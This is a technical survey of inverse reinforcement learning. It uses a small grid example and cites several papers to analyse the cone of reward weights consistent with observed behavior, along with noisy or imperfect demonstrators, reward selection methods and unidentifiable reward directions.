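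Random transitions complicate this, because a single trajectory doesn't show what the teacher would have done after other outcomes. In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) consider a learner that knows the teacher's action in every state the teacher can reach from the start, but in no others. They prove that the teacher's policy is optimal from the start exactly when, in each state it can reach, its action is at least as good as every alternative *for every possible choice of actions in the states it can't reach*. In the two-step problem, a teacher that chooses a never reaches y, so a must be at least as good as both b followed by c₁ and b followed by c₂, which is the exact condition found above.

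Unlike BEC(π), the resulting set does not constrain the choice in y. Lazzati and colleagues consider such a constraint unnecessary when the learned reward will only train an agent that starts where the teacher did, because that agent will not reach y either. The constraint would matter for an agent that starts somewhere else.

Their result still requires the learner to know where the rejected actions lead, which a fixed set of recordings may never show. When this information is missing, they bound the unknown set of rewards between two other sets. The inner set contains the rewards that make the teacher optimal under every transition function that fits the data, and the outer set contains the rewards that do so under at least one.

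Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022) argue in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that people who watch a robot probably don't reason with single deviations. Their example is a delivery robot that loses 3 points for crossing mud and 1 for each action. If it takes two extra actions to avoid the mud, an observer can infer that the penalty for mud is at least as large as the penalty for two actions. But the standard formula can also compare the robot's path with a route that avoids mud at first and later goes straight through it, and no reward in their domain would produce that route. Lee and colleagues instead compare the demonstration with the complete route that a person would expect, given what the person already believes about the weights. In their user study, demonstrations chosen this way improved people's predictions of the robot's behavior on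 difficult tests but worsened them on easy ones.

### One wrong move

Suppose now that the teacher has the weights (−1, −4) and shows the learner its action in every cell, but mistakenly goes left in cell 2. The demonstrated policy then crosses the grey cell, and its behavioral equivalence class is the neighboring cone, 2.539w₀ ≤ w₁ ≤ w₀, which does not contain the true weights. The learner cannot detect the mistake from the demonstration, because the mistaken policy is optimal for a reward such as (−1, −2). An agent trained on that reward will cross the grey cell each time it starts from cell 2, and its return under the true weights will be lower by 5.41 − 4.0951 = 1.3149.

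A mistake in cell 4 is easier to detect. If the teacher goes up from there, through the grey cell, and does everything else as before, its route from cell 2 is 5, 4, 1 and 0, a detour that still passes through the grey cell. The choice in cell 4 requires w₁ ≥ w₀, and the choice in cell 2 now requires w₁ ≤ 9.1w₀. Together with w₀ ≤ 0, these leave only the zero vector. Zero weights satisfy all such inequalities, so the set is never empty, but a set that contains only zero is a clear sign that something is wrong. The learner can therefore detect an error only if the erroneous policy is not optimal under any non-zero reward that the features can express.

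The usual remedy is to let the teacher's choices be noisy. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning gives an action the probability

P(a | s, w) = exp(αQ\*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(αQ\*(s, b)),

a rule known as softmax, in which α measures how reliably the teacher picks the best action. With α = 0 it chooses at random. Take the correct move, down from cell 2. With α = 1 its probability is 0.42 under the weights (−1, −4) and 0.11 under (−1, −1), so seeing it once favors the former by a factor of less than four. With α = 10 the probabilities are 0.995 and about one in a million. Only as α goes to infinity does the probability under every weight vector that makes the move suboptimal go to zero. Brown and Niekum's proof for Bayesian learners depends on that limit, and Larian and colleagues need the same limit to turn comparisons, corrections and emergency stops into half-spaces.

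At any finite α the learner rules out no reward weights, so later evidence can outweigh a single mistake. Doubling all the weights has the same effect as doubling α. With α = 1, for example, the correct move has probability 0.59 under (−2, −8) but 0.42 under (−1, −4), though the two rewards have the same optimal policies. The set of rewards that fit well is therefore no longer a cone, and behavior that looks consistent leads the learner to larger weights.

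### Demonstrators with a known margin of error

Between certain elimination and a softmax there is a middle course, which is to keep a reward if the demonstration is nearly optimal under it. Huang and colleagues include this among their models of human observers, with a tolerance for how far the demonstrated path may fall short. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* builds a whole method on it, for demonstrators who are all imperfect. Each demonstrator k comes with a declared upper bound ε_k on the return it loses by not being optimal. If d_k is its occupancy measure, a table of rewards r remains feasible when

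r·(d − d_k) ≤ ε_k for every possible occupancy measure d.

When ε_k = 0, this is the condition for an optimal demonstrator. A positive ε_k moves the boundary of each half-space outwards. The method then intersects the sets for all the demonstrators.

The slip in cell 2 shows the effect. Fix the white reward at −1. If the learner takes the shortcut to be optimal, it concludes that w₁ ≥ −2.539 and loses the true value, −4. If instead it allows a loss of up to ε from cell 2, the detour's return of −4.0951 may exceed the shortcut's return of −1.81 + 0.9w₁ by that much, which gives

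w₁ ≥ −(2.2851 + ε)/0.9.

The limit is about −4.09 with ε = 1.4, which keeps the true reward, and −3.65 with ε = 1, which excludes it again. So the paper's guarantees assume that the declared bounds do not exclude any reward the learner is trying to recover.

Fixing the white reward was necessary because the shifted half-spaces contain a region around the origin, so any weights would satisfy the constraints if scaled down enough. The paper prevents this by requiring the rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1.

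Several bad demonstrators can reveal what a good one would do if their weaknesses differ and their bounds are tight, because a wrong reward that is compatible with one of them then makes another look worse than its bound permits. In a test on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the amount by which the truly optimal policy fell short of the best return under the learned reward dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. A maximum entropy method, which fits a softmax-like model to all the data together, barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550. It tends to assign high rewards to whatever the demonstrators do often, including their shared mistakes.

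The comparison somewhat favors the new method, which also uses a baseline policy, assumed to be worse than the demonstrators, to select one reward from the feasible set. In practice, the bounds may be unknown. The paper suggests starting with loose bounds and tightening them while checking how well the learned reward performs on held-out data, which is sensible but gives up the guarantee. An earlier paper, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024), assumes that the learner observes an optimal expert as well as imperfect ones, and shows that the imperfect experts can then greatly reduce the remaining ambiguity.

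### From a set to a score

Even with a margin, a reward is either in the set or out of it. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, argue that this is too coarse, and illustrate it with an expert who can eat a muffin, a cake or a soup and chooses the muffin. One candidate reward gives the muffin 0.99, the cake 1 and the soup 0. A second gives the muffin 0, the cake 1 and the soup 0. Neither makes the muffin optimal, so the feasible set excludes both, but the first is clearly the smaller error. They propose to score a reward r by the expert's loss under it,

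C(r) = J\*(r) − J^π(r),

where J^π(r) is the expert's expected return from the start and J\*(r) is the best possible return. The two rewards score 0.01 and 1. A score of zero means that r is feasible. For an expert whose loss is known to lie between L and U, the score is the distance from C(r) to that interval.

Their main reason for the change is statistical. Consider a one-step problem with two actions and a very large number S of states. Its single feature is 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, with a weight θ between −1 and 1. If the expert takes the first action everywhere, every θ from 0 to 1 is feasible, but if it takes the second action in one state, only θ = 0 is. A learner that hasn't seen the expert in every state cannot tell these cases apart, so it needs at least S observations to learn the set reliably, even though only one number is unknown. The score is far less sensitive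 to a single state. If all starting states are equally likely, the one exception raises the score of θ = 1 from 0 to 1/S. A learner can therefore estimate the score from a sample of trajectories, and Lazzati and colleagues give an algorithm that accepts or rejects a proposed reward by comparing its estimated score with a threshold.

Scores are comparable only between rewards on a common scale, because the score shrinks in proportion to the reward. In the grid, with cell 2 as the start and the detour as the demonstration, the weights (−1, −2.5) lie just outside the class and score 0.035, while (−1, −1) scores 1.385, which seems like the right order. But (−0.01, −0.01), which has the same optimal policies as (−1, −1), scores 0.014 and so appears more compatible than (−1, −2.5).

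A low score also doesn't guarantee that an agent maximizing the reward will do what the expert wants. If the soup is worth 1 and the cake 0, with the muffin still at 0.99, the score is again 0.01. Lazzati and colleagues regard the equal scores as correct, because someone who eats a muffin reveals nothing about how cake compares with soup. The expert's choice is nearly optimal under either reward, but an agent maximizing the first will eat cake and one maximizing the second will eat soup, even though the expert may detest one of them.

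## The shape of the cone of consistent rewards

If the agent is exactly optimal and the learner sees its whole policy, the learner can use BEC(π) itself, without margins or scores. For a finite MDP, this set is a closed convex cone because it is an intersection of closed half-spaces whose boundaries pass through the origin. Multiplying a consistent reward by a positive number therefore keeps it consistent, and a policy that is optimal for two rewards is also optimal for any weighted average of them.

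A policy that is optimal under the sum of two weight vectors need not be optimal under both. For example, the weights (−1, −4) are the sum of (0, −4) and (−1, 0). The grid policy is optimal under the sum and under (0, −4), but not under (−1, 0), because an agent in cell 1 then does better by staying in the grey cell forever, where it incurs no penalty.

The cone is closed, meaning that it includes its boundary, because the inequalities that define it use ≥ instead of >. In *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*, Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024) prove that the costs under which a policy is optimal from a given starting distribution form a closed convex cone even with infinitely many states and actions. For each tolerance ε > 0, they also define an approximate set of costs, under which the policy falls short of the optimum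 by at most ε(2 − γ)/(1 − γ), or 11ε when γ = 0.9. The exact set is the intersection of all the approximate ones, so with finitely many features, a learner that lowers its tolerance to zero can converge only to consistent costs. The cone of a finite MDP is polyhedral because finitely many half-spaces define it, but in the infinite case the cone can be round.

### Inequalities and rays

By a theorem of Minkowski and Weyl, every polyhedral cone also has a description by generators. These are finitely many vectors whose sums, with non-negative coefficients, make up the whole cone. In the grid, the inequalities w₀ ≤ 0 and w₁ ≤ 2.539w₀ imply all the others, and the generators are (0, −1) and (−1, −2.539). Each generator lies on the boundary of one inequality and satisfies the other. Any weights in the cone can be written as

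(w₀, w₁) = (2.539w₀ − w₁) · (0, −1) + (−w₀) · (−1, −2.539).

The two coefficients are the amounts by which the weights satisfy the two inequalities. For (−1, −4) they are 1.461 and 1.

The angle between the two rays is arctan(1/2.539) = 21.5°, so the cone takes up about 6% of all directions. The 45° wedge from the cell 5 demonstration takes up 12.5%.

Inequalities make it easy to test whether given weights belong to the cone, and rays make it easy to produce weights that do. Converting one description into the other takes a line of algebra with two features but can be impractical with more. For example, if there are eleven weights and each of the first ten must lie between −w₁₁ and w₁₁, 20 inequalities define the cone, but it has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 generating rays, one for each choice of signs. Most methods never compute the rays because the inequalities come directly from the MDP.

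### One free reward for every state and action

The cone has an especially regular shape in the tabular case, where every state-action pair has its own reward. The recipe for constructing consistent rewards then gives each one the form R(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − A(s, a), with free values V and penalties A ≥ 0 on the rejected actions. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, add that V must be the optimal value function of R, and that A(s, a) is the amount by which action a falls short of the best action (they write it with the opposite sign). So A(s, a) = Q(s, π(s)) − Q(s, a), which is the left-hand side of the half-space constraint for action a in state s.

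Without the requirement that A ≥ 0, the formula produces every possible table of rewards exactly once. Evaluating π under a given table recovers V, and subtraction then gives the penalties. The |S| values and |S|(|A| − 1) penalties total |S||A|, the number of rewards. Lazzati and Metelli confirm that the correspondence is one-to-one by showing that the determinant of the map from (V, A) to R has the same absolute value as that of I − γT_π, which is never zero. V and A are therefore another set of coordinates for the rewards, in which each constraint requires a single coordinate to be non-negative.

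The |S|(|A| − 1) constraints are therefore linearly independent, and none is redundant. Setting one penalty to −1 and every other coordinate to zero gives a reward of 1 for a single rejected action and 0 for everything else. This reward violates the constraint for that action but satisfies all the others, so the others do not imply that constraint. Changing the sign gives a reward of −1 for the same action, which generates a ray of the cone. A consistent reward is therefore a sum of nonnegative penalties on rejected actions plus the terms in V, which can have either sign and make up the lineality space.

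The grid has 21 rewards in tabular form, four for each of the five cells where the agent makes a choice and one for the terminal cell. These correspond to six values and fifteen penalties, and all fifteen inequalities are needed. With one weight for white and one for grey, two inequalities are enough. The features confine the rewards to a plane in the 21-dimensional space, and BEC(π) is the slice of the large cone that lies in this plane, which can miss most of the cone's sides. For example, bumping into the upper edge and bumping into the right edge from cell 2 have separate entries in the table, so they can have different rewards. When the reward depends only on the cell, the two moves have the same consequences and give the same inequality.

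An optimal policy shows which penalties can be zero, but not how large the others are. A softmax expert with a known α also shows their sizes, because A(s, a) is then 1/α times the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of the expert's most likely action in s to the probability of a. Only V remains free, so the consistent set has |S| dimensions instead of |S||A|.

### Policies as corners of a polytope

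The same cone appears from another direction if we describe a policy by its occupancy measure d(s, a), the discounted frequency of each state-action pair. Let p₀(s) be the probability of starting in s. The visits to each state must balance:

Σ_a d(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ T(s | s′, a′) d(s′, a′),

where the second sum runs over all states s′ and actions a′. The left side counts the visits on which the agent takes some action, and the right side counts the ways of getting there. Every non-negative solution is the occupancy measure of some policy. Because the conditions are linear, the solutions form a polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon.

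The expected return is r·d, so an optimal policy is a point of the polytope that lies as far as possible in the direction r. The normal cone at a point is the set of rewards for which that point is optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* describes the feasible rewards for an optimal demonstrator as a normal cone restricted by the normalization of the rewards. At a corner of a polygon, the normal cone is the wedge between the outward perpendiculars of the two sides that meet there. At any other point on a side, it is a single ray.

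Suppose that every state has a positive starting probability. Every policy then visits every state, different policies have different occupancy measures, and the corners of the polytope are the deterministic policies. From the corner for π, one edge leads to each policy that differs from π in a single state. If the new policy takes b in state s, moving to it changes the expected return by

d′(s) · (Q(s, b) − V(s)),

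where d′(s) is the new policy's discounted number of visits to s. This number is positive, so the return does not rise along the edge exactly when w satisfies the half-space constraint for b in s. A corner of a polytope maximizes a linear function if no edge from it leads upward. That gives a second proof that checking single deviations is enough, and it shows that the normal cone is BEC(π).

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that every policy visits every state, and note that a lower bound on the starting probabilities guarantees this. They also note that rewards of the form V(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′) form an |S|-dimensional space perpendicular to the polytope. Adding such a reward shifts every policy's return by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

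If some states have no chance of being the start, the normal cone can be larger than BEC(π), because it does not constrain choices in states that π never visits. For instance, if the agent always starts in cell 5, the policy that takes the detour from cell 2 and the policy that takes the shortcut share one point of the polytope, and the normal cone at that point is the 45° wedge that contains both of their classes. The normal cone and BEC(π) are equal if every state has some chance of being the start, but this condition is not necessary. If the agent always starts in cell 2, the normal cone for the color weights equals BEC(π), although the agent never visits cell 1.

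### How the cones fit together

Every weight vector has at least one deterministic optimal policy, so the classes of the deterministic policies cover the whole weight space. Any two of these classes are either identical or meet in a common face, such as a shared boundary ray, because they are normal cones of a polytope. This holds for weights as well as for tables of rewards, since the feature counts are linear in d and therefore form a polytope too.

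We can draw the result for the grid. If the agent is equally likely to start in any of cells 1 to 5, the 1,024 deterministic policies are the corners of a 15-dimensional polytope, but their average white and grey counts all fall within a hexagon. Each corner of the hexagon corresponds to a cone of weights.

| Optimal behavior | Weights | Angle | White count | Grey count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go home, with the detour from cell 2 (the policy π) | w₀ ≤ 0, w₁ ≤ 2.539w₀ | 21.5° | 2.609 | 0.200 |
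| Go home, with the shortcut from cell 2 | 2.539w₀ ≤ w₁ ≤ w₀ | 23.5° | 2.152 | 0.380 |
| Go home, through grey from cells 2, 4 and 5 | w₀ ≤ w₁ ≤ 0.1w₀ | 39.3° | 1.810 | 0.722 |
| Go home from cell 3, otherwise go to the grey cell and stay | 0.1w₀ ≤ w₁ ≤ 0 | 5.7° | 1.160 | 7.220 |
| Go to the grey cell from everywhere and stay | w₁ ≥ 0, w₁ ≥ w₀ | 135° | 1.160 | 8.840 |
| Stay on white cells forever | w₀ ≥ 0, w₁ ≤ w₀ | 135° | 9.800 | 0.200 |

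The cones' angles add up to 360°. The detour and shortcut cones share the ray through (−1, −2.539), and with those weights both routes from cell 2 return −4.0951. The side of the hexagon between the detour and shortcut corners has direction (−0.457, 0.18), which is perpendicular to that ray. Moving along this side replaces white visits with grey ones at a rate that leaves the return unchanged under those weights.

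Six cones correspond to 224 policies. The first two cones correspond to one policy each. The next three correspond to two policies each, because going left and going up from cell 5 are equally good in those cones. The last corresponds to 216 policies, because there are many ways to stay on white cells. The remaining 800 policies are optimal only on a boundary between cones or when all weights are zero.

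### Measuring the cone

The size of the cone is a natural measure of how much uncertainty a demonstration leaves a learner. But every cone with an interior has infinite volume, so we have to measure a bounded piece of it, and the result depends on which piece we choose. By angle, the detour cone takes up 6.0% of all directions and the shortcut cone 6.5%. If we instead draw weights uniformly from the square with corners at (±1, ±1), the shares are 4.9% and 7.6%. A learner that picks weights at random from the 45° wedge would then take the shortcut 61% of the time, rather than 52%.

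Rescaling a feature also changes the cone's angle. If the white feature is 2 instead of 1 in white cells, half the white weight gives the same rewards. The angle of the detour cone then falls from 21.5° to 11.1°, although the environment and the agent are the same.

Cakmak and Lopes estimated the cone's volume by sampling so they could choose demonstrations that shrink it. They drew points from the cube [−1, 1]^k and counted the fraction that satisfied every constraint. Brown and Niekum list three problems with using volume. Computing it exactly is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Sampling fails in high dimensions because the cone can occupy a tiny part of the cube. If 20 weights must all be non-negative, for instance, only about one sampled point in a million satisfies the constraints. And if a teacher demonstrates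 two tied actions, the remaining weights lie on a flat surface, which has zero volume even if much uncertainty remains.

In their experiment on nine-by-nine grids, the sampling method stopped too early. With 100,000 sampled points, it chose about 5 state-action pairs on average, and the learner then picked a wrong action in 31% of states. With ten million points, it chose about 8 pairs and took nearly three hours, and the error rate was still 19%. Their own method, which covers the inequalities directly without estimating a volume, took about a second and had an error rate under 1%. They also consider hit-and-run sampling, which moves between points inside the region along random lines and so wastes no samples outside it. This method still requires the region to have an interior, and it takes many steps before the points are representative.

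Even an exact volume can be misleading as a probability. Drawing rewards uniformly from a cube seems neutral, but Lazzati and Metelli prove that it can favor some policies over others. In their example, an agent in state 1 can stay or move to state 2, where it must remain but can choose between two actions. As γ approaches 1, the policy that stays in state 1 and would choose the first action in state 2 is optimal if

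r(1, stay) ≥ r(2, first) ≥ r(2, second).

Three independent draws fall in that order one time in six. There are four deterministic policies, so a neutral distribution would give each a quarter, but the two that leave state 1 get a third each because leaving gives the agent the better of two rewards. This bias depends on the environment, and averaging over uniformly random transition functions cancels it out for deterministic policies.

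### Choosing one reward from the cone

Rewards that are consistent with the same behavior in one environment may have different optimal policies in a new one. The simplest way to choose a policy for the new environment is to optimize any consistent reward, with no guarantee that it is the right one. A more cautious way is to minimize the worst loss over all consistent rewards, but this fails on the full cone because scaling up a reward scales up the loss without limit. Lazzati and Metelli give an example in which every policy has an infinite worst-case loss. Restricting the rewards to a cube keeps the worst-case loss finite, but the minimization is then generally hard to compute.

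*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* selects the reward that maximizes the gap between the demonstrators' average return and a baseline policy's. The method is a linear program, and a linear function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner, so the selected reward tends to lie on the boundary of the cone. On the grid, with |w₀| + |w₁| = 1 and the shortcut policy as the baseline, the method selects (0, −1). White cells then have zero reward, and staying on them is as good as going home. The paper suggests an additional penalty that keeps undemonstrated actions strictly worse than the best ones, which pushes the choice toward the interior.

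Lazzati and Metelli propose the centroid, which is the average of the consistent rewards within some bounded region. This average is itself consistent because the set of consistent rewards is convex. A policy that is optimal for the centroid also minimizes the average loss over these rewards, where the loss of a policy π′ under a reward r is the best possible return minus the return of π′. Averaged over r, the best possible return does not depend on π′, and the return of π′ equals its return under the centroid. The result holds even in a new environment with extra constraints on what the agent may do.

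To avoid the bias of the cube, they bound V and A instead of the rewards, which makes the class of each deterministic policy a box in these coordinates. They adjust the bound on V to offset how much the conversion to rewards stretches or shrinks space, so all the boxes have the same volume. The centroid of a box is its midpoint. V's range is symmetric around zero, so V averages zero, while every penalty averages half its upper bound C. The average reward is therefore 0 for the expert's actions and −C/2 for all others, which rescales to 1 and 0. In states the expert never visits, each action is equally likely to be the best, so each has an average rescaled reward of 1/|A|.

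The formula doesn't involve the transition function, so the learner needs only a record of what the expert did. Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the formula recovers the centroid exactly from log(m/δ)/p trajectories, where m is the number of states the expert visits and p is the chance that a trajectory includes the least likely of them. Each trajectory must have at least as many steps as there are states. With m = 100, p = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, 77 trajectories are enough. They also prove that planning with the centroid in the original environment gives a policy that is optimal under the expert's true reward.

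The evidence for new environments is limited to small simulations on a ten-by-ten grid, where the arrow actions later move the agent in the opposite direction. The policy from the centroid resembled the policy whose visits and actions come closest to the expert's, except that it treated all the states the expert had visited as equally important. The simulations compare behaviors, not returns under a true reward, so they show what kind of imitation the method produces but not whether an expert would want it. The centroid rewards choosing "right" in a given cell even when "right" now moves the agent left. The paper also proves that equal volumes in the original environment don't carry over to others. The method works only with tables of rewards, so it cannot infer from the detour in the grid that the agent dislikes grey.

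The same lesson applies to a centroid of the color weights. Within the square used above, the detour cone is a triangle with corners (0, 0), (0, −1) and (−0.394, −1), and its centroid is (−0.131, −0.667). This makes a grey cell 5.08 times as bad as a white one, whereas under the true weights it is four times as bad. The two rewards have the same optimal policy in the grid, but different ones in an environment where avoiding one grey visit takes 4.5 extra white visits. There an agent with the centroid weights would go around the grey cell, and an agent with the true weights would walk through it.

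## Zero reward, unidentifiable directions and tied actions

The six cones of the grid all meet at one point, w = 0. Zero reward makes every policy optimal, so it belongs to every behavioral equivalence class. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) adds that watching the agent in more environments can't rule out zero reward, because it is consistent with the agent's behavior in all of them.

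A learner that returns any weights satisfying the constraints may thus return zero, and an agent trained on zero reward may do anything. A learner also cannot always recognize when an agent's true reward is zero. An indifferent agent might happen to walk around the grey cell every time, just as an agent with weights (−1, −4) does, and a learner that answered "zero" for this behavior would be wrong about the second agent. Amin and Singh therefore define success so that the learner may give any answer when the true reward is trivial.

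### Directions that behavior cannot reveal

Other weights can be as uninformative as zero. Suppose that w and −w both belong to BEC(π). Under w, π has the highest possible value from every state. It also has the lowest, because reversing the sign of every reward turns the best policies into the worst. So all policies must have the same value under w. These weights form the lineality space of the cone,

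L = {w : n·w = 0 for every normal n}.

The subspace L contains exactly the weights under which every policy is optimal, so within one environment it is the same for every π. Adding a member of L to the agent's weights changes the value of all policies from a given state by the same amount, so the change cannot be detected from the agent's choices. The dimension of L is k minus the number of linearly independent normals.

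In the grid, the normals (−1, 0) and (2.539, −1) are independent, so L contains only zero. L can be larger when the demonstration is incomplete. If the learner sees only the move up from cell 3, all three inequalities reduce to w₀ ≤ 0. Both (0, 1) and (0, −1) satisfy them, so the learner has learned nothing about the weight on grey.

L is much larger when every state-action pair has its own reward. In the coordinates V and A, it consists of the rewards whose penalties are all zero, and so has dimension |S|:

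R(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

These rewards make no difference because their discounted sum collapses. In a deterministic environment, for example, an agent that visits s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on collects

V(s₀) − γV(s₁) + γV(s₁) − γ²V(s₂) + … = V(s₀),

which depends only on where it started. In the grid, let V be 1 in cell 4 and 0 elsewhere. Moving into cell 4 from another cell then costs 0.9, and moving out of it earns 1. An agent that passes through pays 0.9 and gets 1 back a step later, when discounting has reduced it to 0.9.

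Researchers call these rewards potential-based terms and usually write them as γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with Φ = −V. The name comes from an analogy with potential energy, which also depends only on position. Designers add these terms to guide an agent while it learns, which is called reward shaping.

As with the softmax expert, even behavior that reveals the size of the penalties does not determine these terms. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers agents that maximize reward plus a bonus for acting randomly. For a fixed environment and starting distribution, their rewards are identifiable only up to potential-based terms and changes that matter with probability zero. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study the same kind of agent over a fixed number of steps T, with a reward that can change at every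 step. For each choice of values, exactly one reward produces the observed policy, so T·|S| numbers remain free. They choose a reward by adding an assumption, such as that it changes as few times as possible.

The number of free dimensions depends on what has to stay the same. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) characterizes the reward changes that preserve every policy's expected return, not just the comparison between policies. The potential must then average zero over the starting states, which removes one dimension and leaves |S| − 1. But rewards in that paper can also depend on the next state, so for each state and action one can move reward between possible next states as long as the expected reward stays the same. This adds |S||A|(|S| − 1) dimensions. With six states and four actions, 125 of the 144 dimensions have no effect on any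 policy's return.

Linear algebra is enough to find a standard representative. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) splits any reward into a potential-based part and a part perpendicular to all potential-based terms. Two rewards that differ only by a potential-based term have the same perpendicular part, which has the smallest sum of squares of any reward reachable by adding such terms. This makes rewards easier to compare, but it gives no basis for choosing between rewards with different penalties.

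### Constant rewards and the end of the process

Whether a constant reward makes all behavior optimal depends on whether the process ends. Lists of degenerate rewards usually include constant rewards along with zero. Amin and Singh write that a constant reward makes all behavior optimal, and Kamoutsi and colleagues say the same of constant costs.

An agent that earns c on each of N steps and then stops has a return of c(1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ). If the process never ends, the return is c/(1 − γ) for every policy, so the constant reward is in L. If the process can end, N depends on the agent's choices, and the agent gets a higher return by ending sooner when c is negative and later when c is positive.

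In the grid, where the agent collects the terminal cell's reward once, (−1, −1) is therefore an informative reward. Its optimal policy takes the shortest path to the terminal cell, through the grey cell, so (−1, −1) violates 2.539w₀ ≥ w₁. The reward (1, 1) violates w₀ ≤ 0. Zero is the only constant reward in BEC(π).

Amin and Singh prove that adding a constant to every reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Their proof relies on each row of the transition matrix summing to 1, so that multiplying the matrix by a constant vector returns the same vector. This step fails when the process ends at cell 0, because that cell's row contains only zeros.

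Suppose instead that the agent stays in cell 0 forever and receives w₀ at every step. Every white cell then has counts (10, 0), and cell 1 has counts (9, 1). Moves between white cells all tie, so twelve of the fifteen normals become zero. The other three, for moving up in cell 1, left in cell 2 and up in cell 4, all equal (10, 0) − (9, 1) = (1, −1). The cone grows from a 21.5° wedge to the half-plane w₀ ≥ w₁. The half-plane contains every constant reward, and L is now the line w₀ = w₁. The layout and the agent's moves are unchanged, but the learner can no longer tell whether white cells are good or bad, or how much worse grey is.

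Both results come from one larger cone. Let z be the reward per step after the agent has reached cell 0 and collected that cell's reward once. The process now goes on forever, so subtracting z from all three rewards changes nothing, and the original inequalities apply to the differences:

w₀ ≤ z and 2.539(w₀ − z) ≥ w₁ − z.

Setting z = 0 gives the original wedge, and z = w₀ gives the half-plane. An observer can learn from behavior only how the rewards compare with z, the reward for being finished, so finding the sign of w₀ requires an assumption about z.

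Software for imitation learning often makes that assumption by accident. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes implementations that treat episodes as having different lengths, which fixes z at zero, while the design of the neural network forces all other rewards to have the same sign. The agent then prolongs episodes if those rewards are positive and ends them early if they are negative, regardless of the demonstrations. *DERAIL* (2020) tests for this with a three-state environment. The agent can alternate between two of the states until time runs out, or move to the third and end the episode. Every reward is +1 in one version and −1 in the other, so the optimal behavior is to keep alternating in the first and to end the episode in the second. An algorithm biased toward ending early will do well on the second version even if it has learned nothing.

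One repair is to learn z from the data. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) adds a feature that marks the state after the end and gives the final step its own reward plus γz/(1 − γ), the value of collecting z forever. Another is to set z explicitly to zero. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) does this for rewards learned from people's preferences between pieces of behavior. Adding a constant to the learned function leaves the fit to those preferences unchanged but can change whether finishing is optimal. Including endless zero-reward steps after the end in the training data determines the constant. For comparisons of algorithms, the *Primer* favors giving every episode the same length, which avoids the problem.

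### Ng and Russell's linear program

Excluding the degenerate rewards still leaves a cone of rewards to choose from. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* proposes choosing the reward that best separates the observed policy from others. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, Ng and Russell maximize the gap between the policy's action and the next-best one, bound the rewards so that the gap can't grow forever, and penalize the sum of the rewards' absolute values, which favors rewards that are zero in most states.

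For feature weights, let n(s, b) be the row of (T_π − T_b)M for state s, as in the table of fifteen inequalities. The program is to maximize

Σ_s min_b n(s, b)·w − λ Σ_i |w_i|

subject to n(s, b)·w ≥ 0 for every state s and rejected action b, and |w_i| ≤ B for every feature i. The states in the sum are those where the agent has a choice. The minimum and the absolute values aren't linear, but extra variables take care of both. *Lecture 23 Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses this device for gaps between whole policies: replace the minimum by a variable and require it to be no larger than any of the gaps. Here that gives

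maximize Σ_s t_s − λ Σ_i u_i
subject to n(s, b)·w ≥ t_s ≥ 0 and −u_i ≤ w_i ≤ u_i ≤ B.

Maximization pushes each t_s up to the smallest gap in its state, and the penalty pushes each u_i down to |w_i|.

The grid is small enough to solve by hand for B = 1 and λ = 0. Let p = −w₀, which cannot be negative. Making grey as bad as possible never lowers the objective, so w₁ = −1. The smallest gaps in cells 1, 3, 4 and 5 are 1.71p, 0.9p, 0.81p and 0.729p, which add up to 4.149p. The smallest gap in cell 2 is the lesser of 0.6561p and 1 − 2.539p. Above p = 0.313, raising p shrinks the gap in cell 2 at a rate of 2.539 but increases the sum of the other four at a rate of 4.149. The optimal p is therefore the value at which the gap in cell 2 reaches zero, p = 1/2.539 = 0.394.

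The solution is w = (−0.394, −1), under which the detour and the shortcut tie, so a method meant to separate the policy from its rivals fails to separate it from the closest one. The objective there is 1.634, compared with 1.201 for the true weights scaled to the same bound, (−0.25, −1). The program maximizes the sum of the gaps, so large gaps in easy states can offset a zero gap in a hard state. Maximizing the smallest gap instead gives (−0.313, −1), under which every rejected action is worse by at least 0.205.

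The penalty doesn't help, because doubling the weights doubles both the gaps and the penalty, so the best solution is either as large as the bound allows or zero. The program still returns (−0.394, −1) when λ is below about 1.17, and returns w = 0 when λ is above that. Brown and Niekum assume that a learner never returns a degenerate reward when a non-degenerate one is available, and state that all standard methods have this property. Ng and Russell's program has it only if λ is small enough.

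The program also assumes that the agent's choices are clear-cut. If an agent mostly chooses between nearly equal options, the program will rank its true reward low. Shehab and colleagues note that there is generally no consensus on how to select one reward from the set, and that the choice often depends on what the reward is for.

### What a normalization assumes

A simpler way to exclude zero is to fix the length of w at 1. This loses no information, since behavior doesn't reveal the scale of the rewards, but a linear program can't impose the constraint because vectors of length 1 form a curved surface. The constraint also leaves the rest of L in place. For example, in the version of the grid that never ends, the constant reward (0.707, 0.707) has length 1 and still makes every policy optimal. Larian and colleagues allow any length up to 1, which makes the volume of the cone finite but includes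 zero again.

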